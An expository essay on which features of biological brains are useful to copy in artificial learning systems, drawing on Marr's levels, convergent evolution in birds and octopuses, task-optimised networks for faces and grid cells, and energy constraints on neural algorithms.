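# Which features of biological brains are useful to copy in artificial learning systems, and which are evolutionary accidents

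## What it means to copy a feature of the brain

Brain-inspired artificial intelligence is the attempt to build learning machines by copying features of animal nervous systems. The practice is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical devices, and the networks behind today's AI systems descend from that description. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, lists four things these networks took from biology: neurons as the units that pass on information, a nonlinear response to input, many layers, and connections whose strength changes with learning. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, is more sceptical, arguing that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

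Brains still have abilities that engineers want in machines. People keep learning throughout life, from far less text than a language model needs, and their brains run on about 20 watts. Brain cells manage this even though they are slow and unreliable and no common clock synchronizes them. Some of these features may be good solutions to problems that any learner faces, while others may exist only because brains are made of living cells or because of the ancestors they descend from. UChicago Medicine's *Harnessing brainpower to refine, enhance artificial intelligence* frames the question as separating the features that exist for computation from those that reflect a compromise with the resources it requires. A feature matters to an engineer for what it adds to an artificial system, and many features that keep an animal alive add nothing.

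### Neurons and artificial networks

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons with some 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. A neuron receives signals mainly through branching arms called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. It passes them to other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a neuron's input exceeds a threshold, it fires a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and runs down the axon. At most synapses, the spike releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter, and GABA is the main inhibitory one. Because spikes are all much alike, a single spike can't show how strong a signal is, but the rate of firing can be one way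 to do so. For example, maggots have a neuron that fires more the further the body stretches. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses.

An artificial network keeps only a little of this. Each of its units takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

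Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset, and f might be a function that turns negative totals into zero. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights 0.5 and −1, and the offset zero, the total is −2, so the unit's output is zero. If the second weight were 1 instead, the output would be 4. Such an output resembles a firing rate more than a spike. Engineers arrange the units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

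Training is the search for good weights. It needs a *loss*, a number that grows with the network's errors. In gradient descent, the computer works out for every weight how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and then moves each weight a small step the opposite way:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The hard part is the derivative, because a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through all the layers after it. Backpropagation solves this. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, multiplying the error signal at each connection by that connection's weight and at each unit by the slope of f. One backward sweep then gives the derivative for every weight in the network. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the method influential in 1986, and as Quanta Magazine notes, it did not come directly from neuroscience.

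Such a network leaves out much of the brain. Modern artificial networks need five to eight layers of units to reach the complexity of a single biological neuron. The hardware also differs. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) contrasts neurons, which store and process information in the same place, with conventional computers, which keep memory and processor apart. An engineer told to "copy the brain" would therefore need to know which property to copy and in how much detail.

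### Three levels of description

The usual tool for this is the distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in *Vision* (1982) between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* explains the three levels with a standard example, the cash register. The task is addition, in which adding zero changes nothing and the order of the items does not matter. The algorithm is to add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The implementation is wires and transistors. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm without wires or transistors, and a machine that works in binary can do the same task with a different algorithm. The University of Basel's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* quotes a passage in which Marr compared studying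 perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics.

Whether a feature is worth copying depends on the level at which it is described. For example, a woman can learn Portuguese without losing her Spanish.

At the level of the task, the feature is her brain's ability to learn without forgetting, which engineers want to copy. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on neuroscience and AI, observes that attempts at continual learning in language models degrade their original training, whereas people consolidate memories daily during sleep with little damage to older ones. But "learn without forgetting" describes the goal without explaining how to reach it.

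At the level of the algorithm, the feature might be replay, in which the brain reactivates old memories so that new learning does not overwrite them. A programmer can copy this, for example, by storing a sample of old training examples and mixing them with new ones. Experiments can test whether this is the best method for a machine.

At the physical level, her neurons release glutamate. Copying glutamate would gain nothing, because a positive weight in an artificial network already does what glutamate does at a synapse.

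Rewording a fact about the brain can move it from one level of description to another. For example, neurons mostly release either an excitatory transmitter or an inhibitory one, a regularity known as Dale's law. A programmer can't use this as a fact about chemistry, but could restate it as a rule that all of a unit's outgoing weights must have the same sign, then impose that rule on a network and test it.

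The levels are also not fully independent. Marr and Poggio described an earlier, four-level version of the scheme in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, and held that the choice of algorithm depends on the available mechanisms as well as on the problem. Marr's example was that biological hardware may favour parallel algorithms and digital electronics serial ones. So the brain may use an algorithm because it is good, or because it is one that neurons can run.

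### Four categories of feature

Once somebody has stated a feature at a definite level, it can go into one of four categories.

A *good solution* helps with a task whatever material the learner runs on. Learning from reward prediction errors is a plausible example. A prediction error is the gap between the reward that a learner expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula, r is the reward just received, V(s) is the total future reward the learner expected from its previous situation, V(s′) is what it expects from the new one, and γ discounts later rewards. When δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate. Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain encode such errors. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had independently formalised the same signal for machines, as the April 2026 version of *NeuroAI and Beyond*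 recounts. Finding the same quantity in both brains and machines suggests that it is a good solution, but one coincidence is not enough to establish that.

A *tissue artefact* is a feature of the brain that helps only because of the limits of living cells, such as their need for energy, their noise and their slow signals. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) gives a clear example involving ion channels, the proteins that produce a neuron's electrical signals by letting charged particles through its membrane. Temperature affects how these proteins behave, and neurons have a redundant set of channels that keeps their electrical properties steady as the temperature changes.

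This is an adaptation in the sense that natural selection favoured the trait for what it does. An animal whose neurons misfired on a cold morning would leave fewer descendants. A digital chip gives the same results at any temperature within its working range, so it does not have the problem that the channels solve. Selection favours traits that help an animal with a particular body survive and reproduce, whether or not they would be useful in other materials, so an engineer learns very little from knowing that a trait is an adaptation. Whittington and Dorrell say that details of this kind serve the brain's algorithms rather than constrain which algorithms it can use.

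Some features of the brain's algorithms may also be tissue artefacts. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses circuits that seem to mix their inputs in many random combinations before any learning takes place. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of the small cells thought to do this, more than half of the brain's neurons. A machine-learning engineer would probably use a layer with adjustable weights instead. Byrnes suggests that brains use random mixing because neurons cannot easily pass error signals back through several layers, although he thinks it also serves other purposes.

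The word "only" in the definition matters. Spikes use energy, which may explain why neurons fire so rarely. Yet a UChicago Medicine article reports that model networks trained faster and did better on a variety of tasks when their spiking was limited. If that result holds up across other networks, rare firing is a good solution, even if brains first evolved it to save energy.

A *historical accident* is a feature that exists because of ancestry or chance, or as a by-product of something else, and was not selected for its own effect. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes imagines a worm's neuron that gives off a molecule. The molecule slightly enlarges a compartment in a cell, which very slightly changes how the worm twitches, which might make the worm a little harder for predators to see. Selection may have favoured the molecule for that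 reason, or the molecule may simply be waste that the cell has to get rid of, in which case its effect on twitching is an accident. Byrnes uses the example to show how hard it would be to find out which explanation is right.

The remaining features are *unresolved cases*, where the evidence does not yet show whether copying them is useful. The spike is one. It suits tissue because it uses little energy, and it may also help with tasks that need precise timing. Fellous and colleagues ask whether all-or-nothing pulses still make sense in brain-inspired hardware, and suggest that packets of several bits could replace them while keeping the advantage of sparse, irregular communication. In *BI 183 Dan Goodman*, a Brain Inspired podcast episode with a creator of software for simulating spiking networks, a speaker laments that after a hundred years nobody knows whether the timing of spikes matters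 in the brain.

### Whether copying requires understanding

Although even questions about the spike remain unresolved, Byrnes argues that engineers need not wait for neuroscience to finish. He holds that brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, requires the brain's high-level algorithms but none of its low-level machinery.

Byrnes begins by conceding that the brain's machinery looks hard to understand. In 1996 Adrian Thompson published a circuit that he had produced by simulated evolution on a reconfigurable chip. It used just 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for its task. It also ran differently on nominally identical chips, apparently because it relied on stray electrical effects that no engineer would have used. Neurons are the product of a similar blind search, and they have many more side effects to exploit. In lobsters and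 crabs, a cluster of about thirty neurons produces a rhythm for the stomach. Byrnes quotes a book by the historian Matthew Cobb, which says that researchers have had the cluster's wiring diagram for years and still cannot fully explain how it works. Byrnes warns that he has not checked the book's references.

But the cluster's function is simple. It makes a rhythm, which Byrnes can write "in one line of Python". He argues more generally that if a circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and then write ordinary code to the same effect. This is because a computation benefits an animal by exploiting some regularity in its surroundings, and a regularity worth exploiting ought to have an intelligible description.

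Byrnes is most confident that this applies to the neocortex, the large outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in another 499, in which case no tidy account of it would exist. He therefore concludes that the principles of human intelligence will be easier to work out than those of a microscopic worm with a hundred neurons. Human intelligence is a known list of abilities, while a full account of the worm would have to cover every effect of every neuron on reproduction.

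In his essay on learning from scratch, he also argues that learning algorithms are much simpler than the things they learn. Gradient descent fits in one line, as above, but nobody can explain all the millions of weights it produces. Someone who wants to build a learner needs only the algorithm.

One reader objected that anything close to the brain's efficiency would require hardware with spikes or something like them. Byrnes replied that a computer could use roughly 10,000 times as much power as a brain, or 200 kilowatts to the brain's 20 watts, before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage. He allows that physical details may affect how much a machine costs, but denies that they affect its abilities.

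A harder objection is that nobody can tell in advance which details belong to the algorithm. The lobster's rhythm is easy to replace because anyone can see the output. With an ability like learning from a few examples, engineers know what the brain can do but not the algorithm it uses, and nothing in the brain marks which molecules are part of the computation and which only support it. Whittington and Dorrell are sympathetic to leaving details out, and they guess that ion channels, spikes, dendrites and several other things usually have little influence on the brain's choice of algorithm. But they also call the matter "hard to predict" and list exceptions. In one of them, dopamine tags memories at synapses and so governs which ones the brain replays. An engineer who copied replay but dismissed dopamine as chemistry would lose the rule for choosing what to replay.

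Byrnes himself has collected such cases in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness follows within minutes or only after several days. This seems to involve molecular changes in certain neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and fade after three hours in one case and eight in the other. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would collect data that made no sense. Byrnes directs these examples at people who hope to simulate a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it, and he remains optimistic about simulating a brain by first understanding it. But he warns that you cannot know whether you have measured the right things until the simulation behaves correctly, and that warning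 also applies to anyone still looking for the algorithm.

Byrnes claims that a short, intelligible description of each useful computation exists, and the objection is about how hard it is to find. He could be right that the description exists but too hopeful about finding it; he calls his expectation that a few decades will suffice a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". If so, low-level biology is worth studying as evidence about the algorithm, even where copying it would be pointless. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, a 2020 paper on what AI can learn from the brain, recommends looking for brain properties that match some regularity in the world and also make a computational model learn better.

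A more direct way to test a doubtful detail is to build it into a network and see whether it helps. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that the field needs to find a "sweet spot" of useful detail, since each addition takes computing power. In preliminary work from 2024, his team programmed artificial neurons to fire at different rates and found that the networks learned better, which suggests that at least some of the variety among real neurons is useful.

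## When a feature counts as a good solution

An inequality makes the definition of a good solution exact. If P is performance, T the task, F the feature and m the material that the learner consists of, then F is a good solution to T when:

P(T, m, with F) > P(T, m, without F), for every suitable material m

For a fair comparison, both learners must get the same data and computing power. A feature also counts as a good solution only for a particular task. An internal map of the surroundings may help a rat find its way home but do nothing for a program that translates Portuguese. To meet the definition, a feature only has to help, and other features might work as well or better.

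The direct way to check the inequality is to build the feature into a network, in an insertion experiment like the one by Ramaswamy's team. But brains have thousands of features, and engineers need a reason to try one before another. They can get one from two arguments before building anything. The first starts from animals whose ancestors evolved the same feature independently, and the second from artificial networks that develop the feature during training.

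### The argument from convergent evolution

Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, an example of convergent evolution. We can conclude from such a case that the task favours the feature only if four conditions hold. The two lineages must share the feature at the level of detail used to describe it. Their last common ancestor must have lacked it. Selection must have favoured it in both lineages because it helped with the same task, so by-products do not count. Nothing else that the lineages share should account for the resemblance.

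If only one lineage has a feature, we can't tell whether the task allows other solutions. As Cao and Yamins (2021) explain in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, the task may have only one solution, which one lineage happened to reach, or it may have many, and the others never evolved. If distant lineages reach similar solutions, the task probably leaves little choice, and if they reach different ones, it evidently leaves some.

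### Bird and mammal brains

Birds and mammals are a good test. Their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago, and both groups include animals that plan ahead and use tools. In both, these abilities depend on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Most of the mammalian pallium is neocortex, a sheet of neurons that anatomists divide into six layers. Birds lack this sheet, and much of their pallium consists of clusters of neurons, many of them in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR.

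Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how two anatomists drew opposite conclusions about the DVR. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced its connections and found circuits like those of the neocortex. In both, one group of neurons receives sensory information from the thalamus, a second combines it, and a third sends the results out of the pallium. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, which suggested separate origins. The resemblance is evidence of a good solution only if Puelles was right, because if the circuit was inherited, the resemblance shows only that neither lineage lost it.

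In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that bear on the dispute. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks cells forming at that moment, and later checked where the marked neurons had settled. This showed the order in which the embryo builds the circuit. They also measured which genes individual cells were using.

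Mice and chicks form the neurons of their sensory circuits in different orders. Mice produce several other kinds of cortical neuron before the ones that receive input from the thalamus, and they produce the combining neurons last. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form are not part of the sensory circuit. Geckos have two circuits, one that develops like the mouse's and one that develops like the chick's. Excitatory neurons also mature into different types in chicks and mice, while the inhibitory neurons are much alike.

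These findings count as evidence of separate origins only if an inherited circuit would still develop in the same place and order. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues state this assumption. The cerebellum is consistent with it, since it develops on the same schedule in all these groups. But a lineage might keep a circuit while the way it develops in the embryo changes. Some researchers also consider cells inherited if they use the same genes, wherever they formed.

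Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues first released the second study as a preprint in 2024, titled *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. They measured which genes were active in 91,829 cells from the chicken pallium and used three methods to compare them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse. Excitatory neurons matched well in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but had diverged in most other regions. One exception was the mesopallium, a part of the bird pallium whose neurons resemble those in the deep layers of mammalian cortex. Bastienne Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types."

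In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues trained deep-learning models on enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. They too found close matches among inhibitory neurons, mixed results among excitatory ones, and a resemblance between the mesopallium and the deep cortical layers.

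So birds and mammals probably evolved the three-stage circuit separately, but from some parts they had both inherited. Experts still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better. Fernando García-Moreno, who helped supervise the first two studies, said both men were right.

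The circuit itself is only modestly useful to an engineer, because almost any machine that turns sensory input into action has to receive signals, combine them and produce an output. The differences between birds and mammals are more useful. Birds build a similar circuit from different excitatory cells, so the specific excitatory cells in the mammalian neocortex can't be necessary for it.

### Whether intelligence needs a six-layered cortex

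Birds also cast doubt on the importance of the six layers. In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024) review evidence that crows, ravens and parrots match great apes on many kinds of test, though their brains weigh at most 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs 400. Ravens, for example, will turn down a small immediate reward and pick a tool that earns them a bigger one the next day.

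One explanation is that bird brains have about twice as many neurons per unit of volume as primate brains, with a larger share of them in the pallium. Even so, a raven has only 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, while a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion. Crows come closer to chimpanzees in the number of neurons that lie between the sensory and motor systems. They have roughly as many of these as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain most involved in planning and flexible behaviour. But this comparison leaves out the neurons of this kind that chimpanzees have outside the prefrontal cortex.

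More than half of the bird pallium processes sensory information, and this part has layers and columns somewhat like those of the neocortex. But the nidopallium caudolaterale, the bird's counterpart to the prefrontal cortex, is a cluster without layers. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that layers may be the best arrangement for representing maps from the eye, ear and skin, and that complex thought is possible without them.

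They propose four other features as "hard to replace": large numbers of these in-between neurons, an area that works like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to such areas, and working memory that relies on short bursts of activity. They call the list speculative, and it mixes levels of description. Dopamine is chemistry that all vertebrates inherited, so the part an engineer could copy is the feedback signal it carries.

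The differences in memory may matter as much. In mammals, the hippocampus and cortex consolidate memories together during sleep, accompanied by certain rhythms of electrical activity. Birds lack key parts of this process, including the sharp bursts in the hippocampus and a connection from there to the prefrontal area. Yet birds that hide food hold the memory records among non-human animals, so the mammalian way of storing memories is not the only good one.

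Mutant mice called *reeler* allow a more direct test of layering. They lack a protein that guides young neurons to their places, so the neurons end up scattered through the depth of the cortex. Guy and Staiger (2017), in *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers*, report that the area for touch loses its layers completely, but the usual cell types are all present and mostly connect to the right partners. The mice perceive depth normally. They learned to swim to a hidden platform marked by a striped pattern as fast as ordinary mice did, and they remembered it months later. In an eight-arm maze they did worse at first but caught up with practice.

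The mutation also damages the cerebellum and makes the mice unsteady, so researchers have given them few demanding tests, and Guy and Staiger limit their conclusion to basic perception and cognition. The mice show only that neurons need not lie in layers. The wiring between the different types of neuron survives, and the division of labour among them may still be important. Layers in an artificial network are different, and the evidence from the mice and the birds doesn't suggest that a network could do without them.

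### The octopus

Octopuses are a harder test of whether a feature is a good solution, because their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, long before either lineage had a large brain. They solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from tanks. A feature they share with vertebrates is less likely to have been inherited from a common ancestor.

One candidate is the wiring of the vertical lobe, a part of the brain that octopuses need to form memories. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how signals there fan out to a middle layer of some 22 million simple cells, each receiving a single input, and then converge on a smaller set of output cells. The mushroom body of insects and the cerebellum of mammals also have this fan-out and convergence. Spreading signals over many cells lets each input activate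 only a few of them, which makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. Synapses in the vertical lobe also grow stronger with use. *Cephalopod Behavior*, a review of octopuses and their relatives, compares this strengthening with the classic cellular basis of learning in mammals, although the overall architecture evolved very differently.

Even here, the separate origins are uncertain. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* compared active genes and found that cells of the vertical lobe resemble those in the mushroom body of a fly. It notes that other biologists have suggested a common origin for mushroom bodies in insects and similar structures in marine worms. If they are right and the common origin extends to the octopus, the fan-out design evolved fewer times than it seems.

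### What lineages share besides the task

Even if the octopus and the mammal evolved the fan-out design separately, both built it from neurons that communicate through similar synapses, so it might just be the best way to use such cells. If Byrnes's explanation of random mixing in the cerebellum is right, for example, every lineage with neurons would have the same trouble passing errors back and might evolve the same way around it. The feature would then be a tissue artefact, however often it had evolved.

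Related lineages share even more, as birds and mammals inherited their inhibitory neurons and much of the genetic machinery that builds a pallium from a common ancestor. Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to make an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates". That could be because intelligence requires certain features or because vertebrate embryos can't develop alternatives.

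In *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, Solé and Seoane (2022) look for cases where the mechanism differs more. Gene networks inside a cell, like networks of neurons, tend to respond only once their input passes a threshold, though the molecules involved are quite different, so thresholds are less likely to be a peculiarity of neurons. But genes are also part of living tissue, and convergence among organisms can show at most that a feature is good for things made the way organisms are. Showing that it is good for any learner requires evidence from a learner without cells.

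### The argument from task-optimised networks

*Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) describes a way to test whether a task explains a property found in people who do it. Researchers train an artificial network on the task without showing it any data from brains, then check whether it has developed the same property. If it has, and networks with different training have not, the task probably explains the property in both people and the network. This assumes that the designers did not build the property in by accident, through the network's structure or through what they trained it to produce.

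Edge detection may be the clearest success. Many neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to edges at a particular angle. Cao and Yamins describe a network by Bruno Olshausen and David Field that had to pass on images accurately while keeping its total activity low. Its units came to respond to edges much as those neurons do. Solé and Seoane cite a statistical analysis of natural images in which edge filters picked out the simplest and most prominent features, so the structure of the images also helps explain why brains and machines both detect edges.

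In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues published the best-known experiment on the later stages of vision, which Elber-Dorozko describes in detail in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*. The team trained networks to recognise objects and chose the structure that performed best, which could sort images into eight categories, such as animals, boats and faces, at near-human level. They then recorded neurons in monkeys looking at 1,600 images. The network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the variance in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, about twice as much as models not optimised for the task. A middle layer best predicted responses in a middle stage of the monkeys' visual system, accounting for 51.7% of the variance.

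However, about half of the variance remained unexplained, and the designers had modelled the network's sequence of stages on the visual system. The match between the two at early, middle and late stages is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the designers had not built in that sequence.

### Faces

In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition* (2023), Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues applied the method to face recognition. People are much worse at recognising faces upside down, and the loss is larger than for most other objects. They are also worse with faces from ethnic groups they have seen little of. Psychologists long took such effects as signs that the brain treats faces in a special way. The team trained some networks to tell individual faces apart and others to recognise objects. Only the face-trained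 networks showed the human pattern. Object-trained networks lacked it even when they had seen just as many faces but only had to detect them.

A network trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones, and a network trained to distinguish cars did worse with upside-down cars. So the inversion effect seems to come from learning fine distinctions among things that nearly always appear the same way up.

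In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs and colleagues asked why the brain has separate areas for faces. They found that networks trained to recognise objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained on faces did poorly on objects. When they trained one network on both tasks, it developed two partly separate systems. Switching off the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition. The researchers had not built in this division, which suggests that specialised areas are a good solution when one system has to do both tasks.

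The results also show that a feature can follow from a good solution without being useful itself. No engineer would want a network to fail on upside-down faces or to have trouble with faces from unfamiliar groups. The trouble with unfamiliar groups depends on experience. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) discuss a face-recognition network with 140 million adjustable parameters, trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. They argue that the same network would show the human bias if its designers left East Asian faces out of the training set. The split between faces and objects probably is useful, but training produces it anyway. If a network already develops a good solution by itself, an engineer gains little by copying that solution from the brain.

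### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Why should a network and a brain end up alike at all? Cao and Yamins answer with what they call the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller the set of systems that can do it. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. In symbols, if S(A) is the set of systems that can do A, then

S(A) ⊆ S(B)

Many very different networks could tell a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories. Nearly all of those could also learn to tell the two shapes apart. A brain and a network that can both sort the photographs belong to this smaller set, so Cao and Yamins expect them to be alike in the ways that matter for the task. They therefore advise modellers to choose difficult, realistic tasks.

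Harder tasks have fewer solutions by definition, but those solutions need not be alike. Few kinds of vehicle can cross an ocean, for example, yet they include both ships and aeroplanes. Researchers have to find out for each hard task whether its solutions are similar. Cao and Yamins describe this as an empirical question and accept that brains face limits on energy and growth that networks do not. They also grant that some features of brains may be due to chance or to the path that evolution took.

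Elber-Dorozko also argues that researchers may pick the wrong task. She imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a radiator. Both warm up when connected to electricity, so the model fits some of the data. But the bulb's thin wire and glass make sense only as a way to produce light. Similarly, people can play chess, but evolution did not shape brains for chess, so a program optimised for it may work quite differently than a brain does. She adds that a model's activity can correlate with activity in a brain that is computing something else.

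### Grid cells

Grid cells are the most disputed case. These neurons lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when a rat reaches any of a set of evenly spaced points, which together form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Many researchers think that grid cells serve path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + v(t)Δt

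Here x is the position, v the velocity and Δt the length of a time step.

In 2018 two groups trained networks on this kind of task and reported units that resembled grid cells. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained their network to report its own position. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained theirs to reproduce the simulated activity of place cells, which each fire around one location, and head-direction cells, which signal which way the head is facing. About a quarter of the units in one layer of the DeepMind network looked like grid cells. Hexagonal grids seemed to be a good solution to path integration that both evolution and training had found.

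For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track position, varying their structure, form of output and many other settings. Most learned to do this, but very few developed grid cells. Grid cells did not appear in networks that gave their position as coordinates, or in those whose simulated place cells had a simple bump of activity around one spot. They appeared when the bump had a ring of inhibition around it, and then only within a narrow range of widths. Making the place cells more realistic, by giving them several firing spots or different sizes, tended to make the grids disappear.

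This undermines the argument in two ways. If thousands of networks can do the task without grids, the task does not require them. And if grids depend on the shape of the place cells, the designers may have built them in unintentionally. A single network that develops a brain-like feature is weak evidence that the feature is a good solution unless we know how many similar networks failed to develop it.

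Some of the researchers whose work was at issue replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022). Ben Sorscher was the first author, and Yamins was among the others. They pointed out that a theory they had published in 2019 already said which networks should develop grids. A bump with an inhibitory ring has a preferred spacing, and a plain bump does not. Networks trained on the ringed kind therefore favour striped patterns with that spacing, in any direction. If the units can't have negative activity, the best combination is three sets of stripes whose wave vectors (arrows at right angles to the stripes, with a length set by the spacing) cancel out:

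k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0

Three arrows of equal length cancel only when they point 120 degrees apart, and stripes in those three directions overlap to form a hexagonal grid. According to Sorscher and colleagues, grids appeared where this theory predicted them, and most of the failures came from settings where it predicted none.

Schaeffer and colleagues answered that this supports their point. If the theory is right, the hexagons come from the place cells the researchers chose, and path integration contributes little. The calculation above includes nothing about movement. Sorscher's side explains well when grids appear, but doesn't show that an animal or a robot needs them to track its position.

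A defender of Cao and Yamins could say that the task was too easy. A network that tracks one point in a small simulated box can store two coordinates, whereas a rat has to keep many places distinct across a much larger area, using noisy neurons. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others set a harder task. They required the network to represent different places differently, to represent each place the same way whatever route led there, and to fit many places into a limited range of activity. They gave it no place cells to imitate. Grid cells of several sizes emerged, as they do in rats.

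The hexagons in that network can't have come from simulated place cells, although the researchers chose the requirements with a good spatial code in mind. The result makes it plausible that grids are a good way to store many positions compactly. This claim is narrower than the one people drew from the 2018 networks, and it would matter only to an engineer whose machine has to store positions this way.

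## When a feature exists because brains are made of tissue

A tissue artefact helps a learner made of living cells:

P(T, cells, with F) > P(T, cells, without F)

But the gain disappears in a material m that lacks the limit behind it:

P(T, m, with F) ≤ P(T, m, without F)

To recognise a tissue artefact, then, an engineer has to find the limit, remove it, and see whether the feature still helps.

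Four limits strongly influence how neurons represent information. Spikes and strong synapses use a lot of energy. Long axons take up space and require a lot of resources to grow and maintain. A neuron's firing rate can't be negative. And under Dale's law, a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Programmers can impose any of these limits on an artificial network and observe how it behaves.

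### Details that serve an algorithm and details that constrain it

Whittington and Dorrell sort biological details by how they affect which algorithms the brain uses. A detail *serves* if it keeps neurons working properly whatever algorithm they run. A detail *constrains* if it rules out some algorithms or makes them require too many resources. In their computer analogy, the impurities added to silicon to control how it conducts electricity serve, because the chip needs them to work but they don't affect which programs it can run. Finite memory constrains, because it limits which programs can run. In the brain, the variety of interneurons (neurons that make local connections) serves by keeping activity stable, while the limited energy supply constrains.

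Energy can decide the algorithm even in a tiny network. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a task with four data points, each with three coordinates. The first two are 1 or −1, and the network has to say whether they match. The third gives the answer away, since it is Δ when they match and −Δ when they don't. A network can read this hint with two hidden units, or it can devote one unit to each of the four points. If the energy cost is the sum of the squared weights, the cheapest version of each solution costs:

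reading the hint: 4/Δ

one unit per point: 8/√(2 + Δ²)

When the hint is faint, with Δ = 0.5, the energy is 8 for reading the hint and about 5.3 for using one unit per point. When Δ = 1, the figures are 4 and about 4.6, so reading the hint takes less energy. The switch happens at Δ = √(2/3), about 0.82. Jarvis and colleagues, who devised the task, had already derived the same threshold from how fast a network learns each solution, so learning speed could also explain the switch.

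Whittington and Dorrell think few biological details act as constraints in this way. They bet that ion channels, spikes, dendrites, the rules by which synapses change, supporting cells called glia, gene expression, the balance between excitation and inhibition, and rhythmic activity play a lesser role in most known cases. They suggest that cortical layers, local circuits and neurotransmitters affect how neurons carry out an algorithm but not which algorithm they carry out. Their main evidence is that models without most of these details have been surprisingly successful. For example, models of the cerebellum and of how animals track their head direction use little more than simple units and weights, yet they help explain what individual neurons do.

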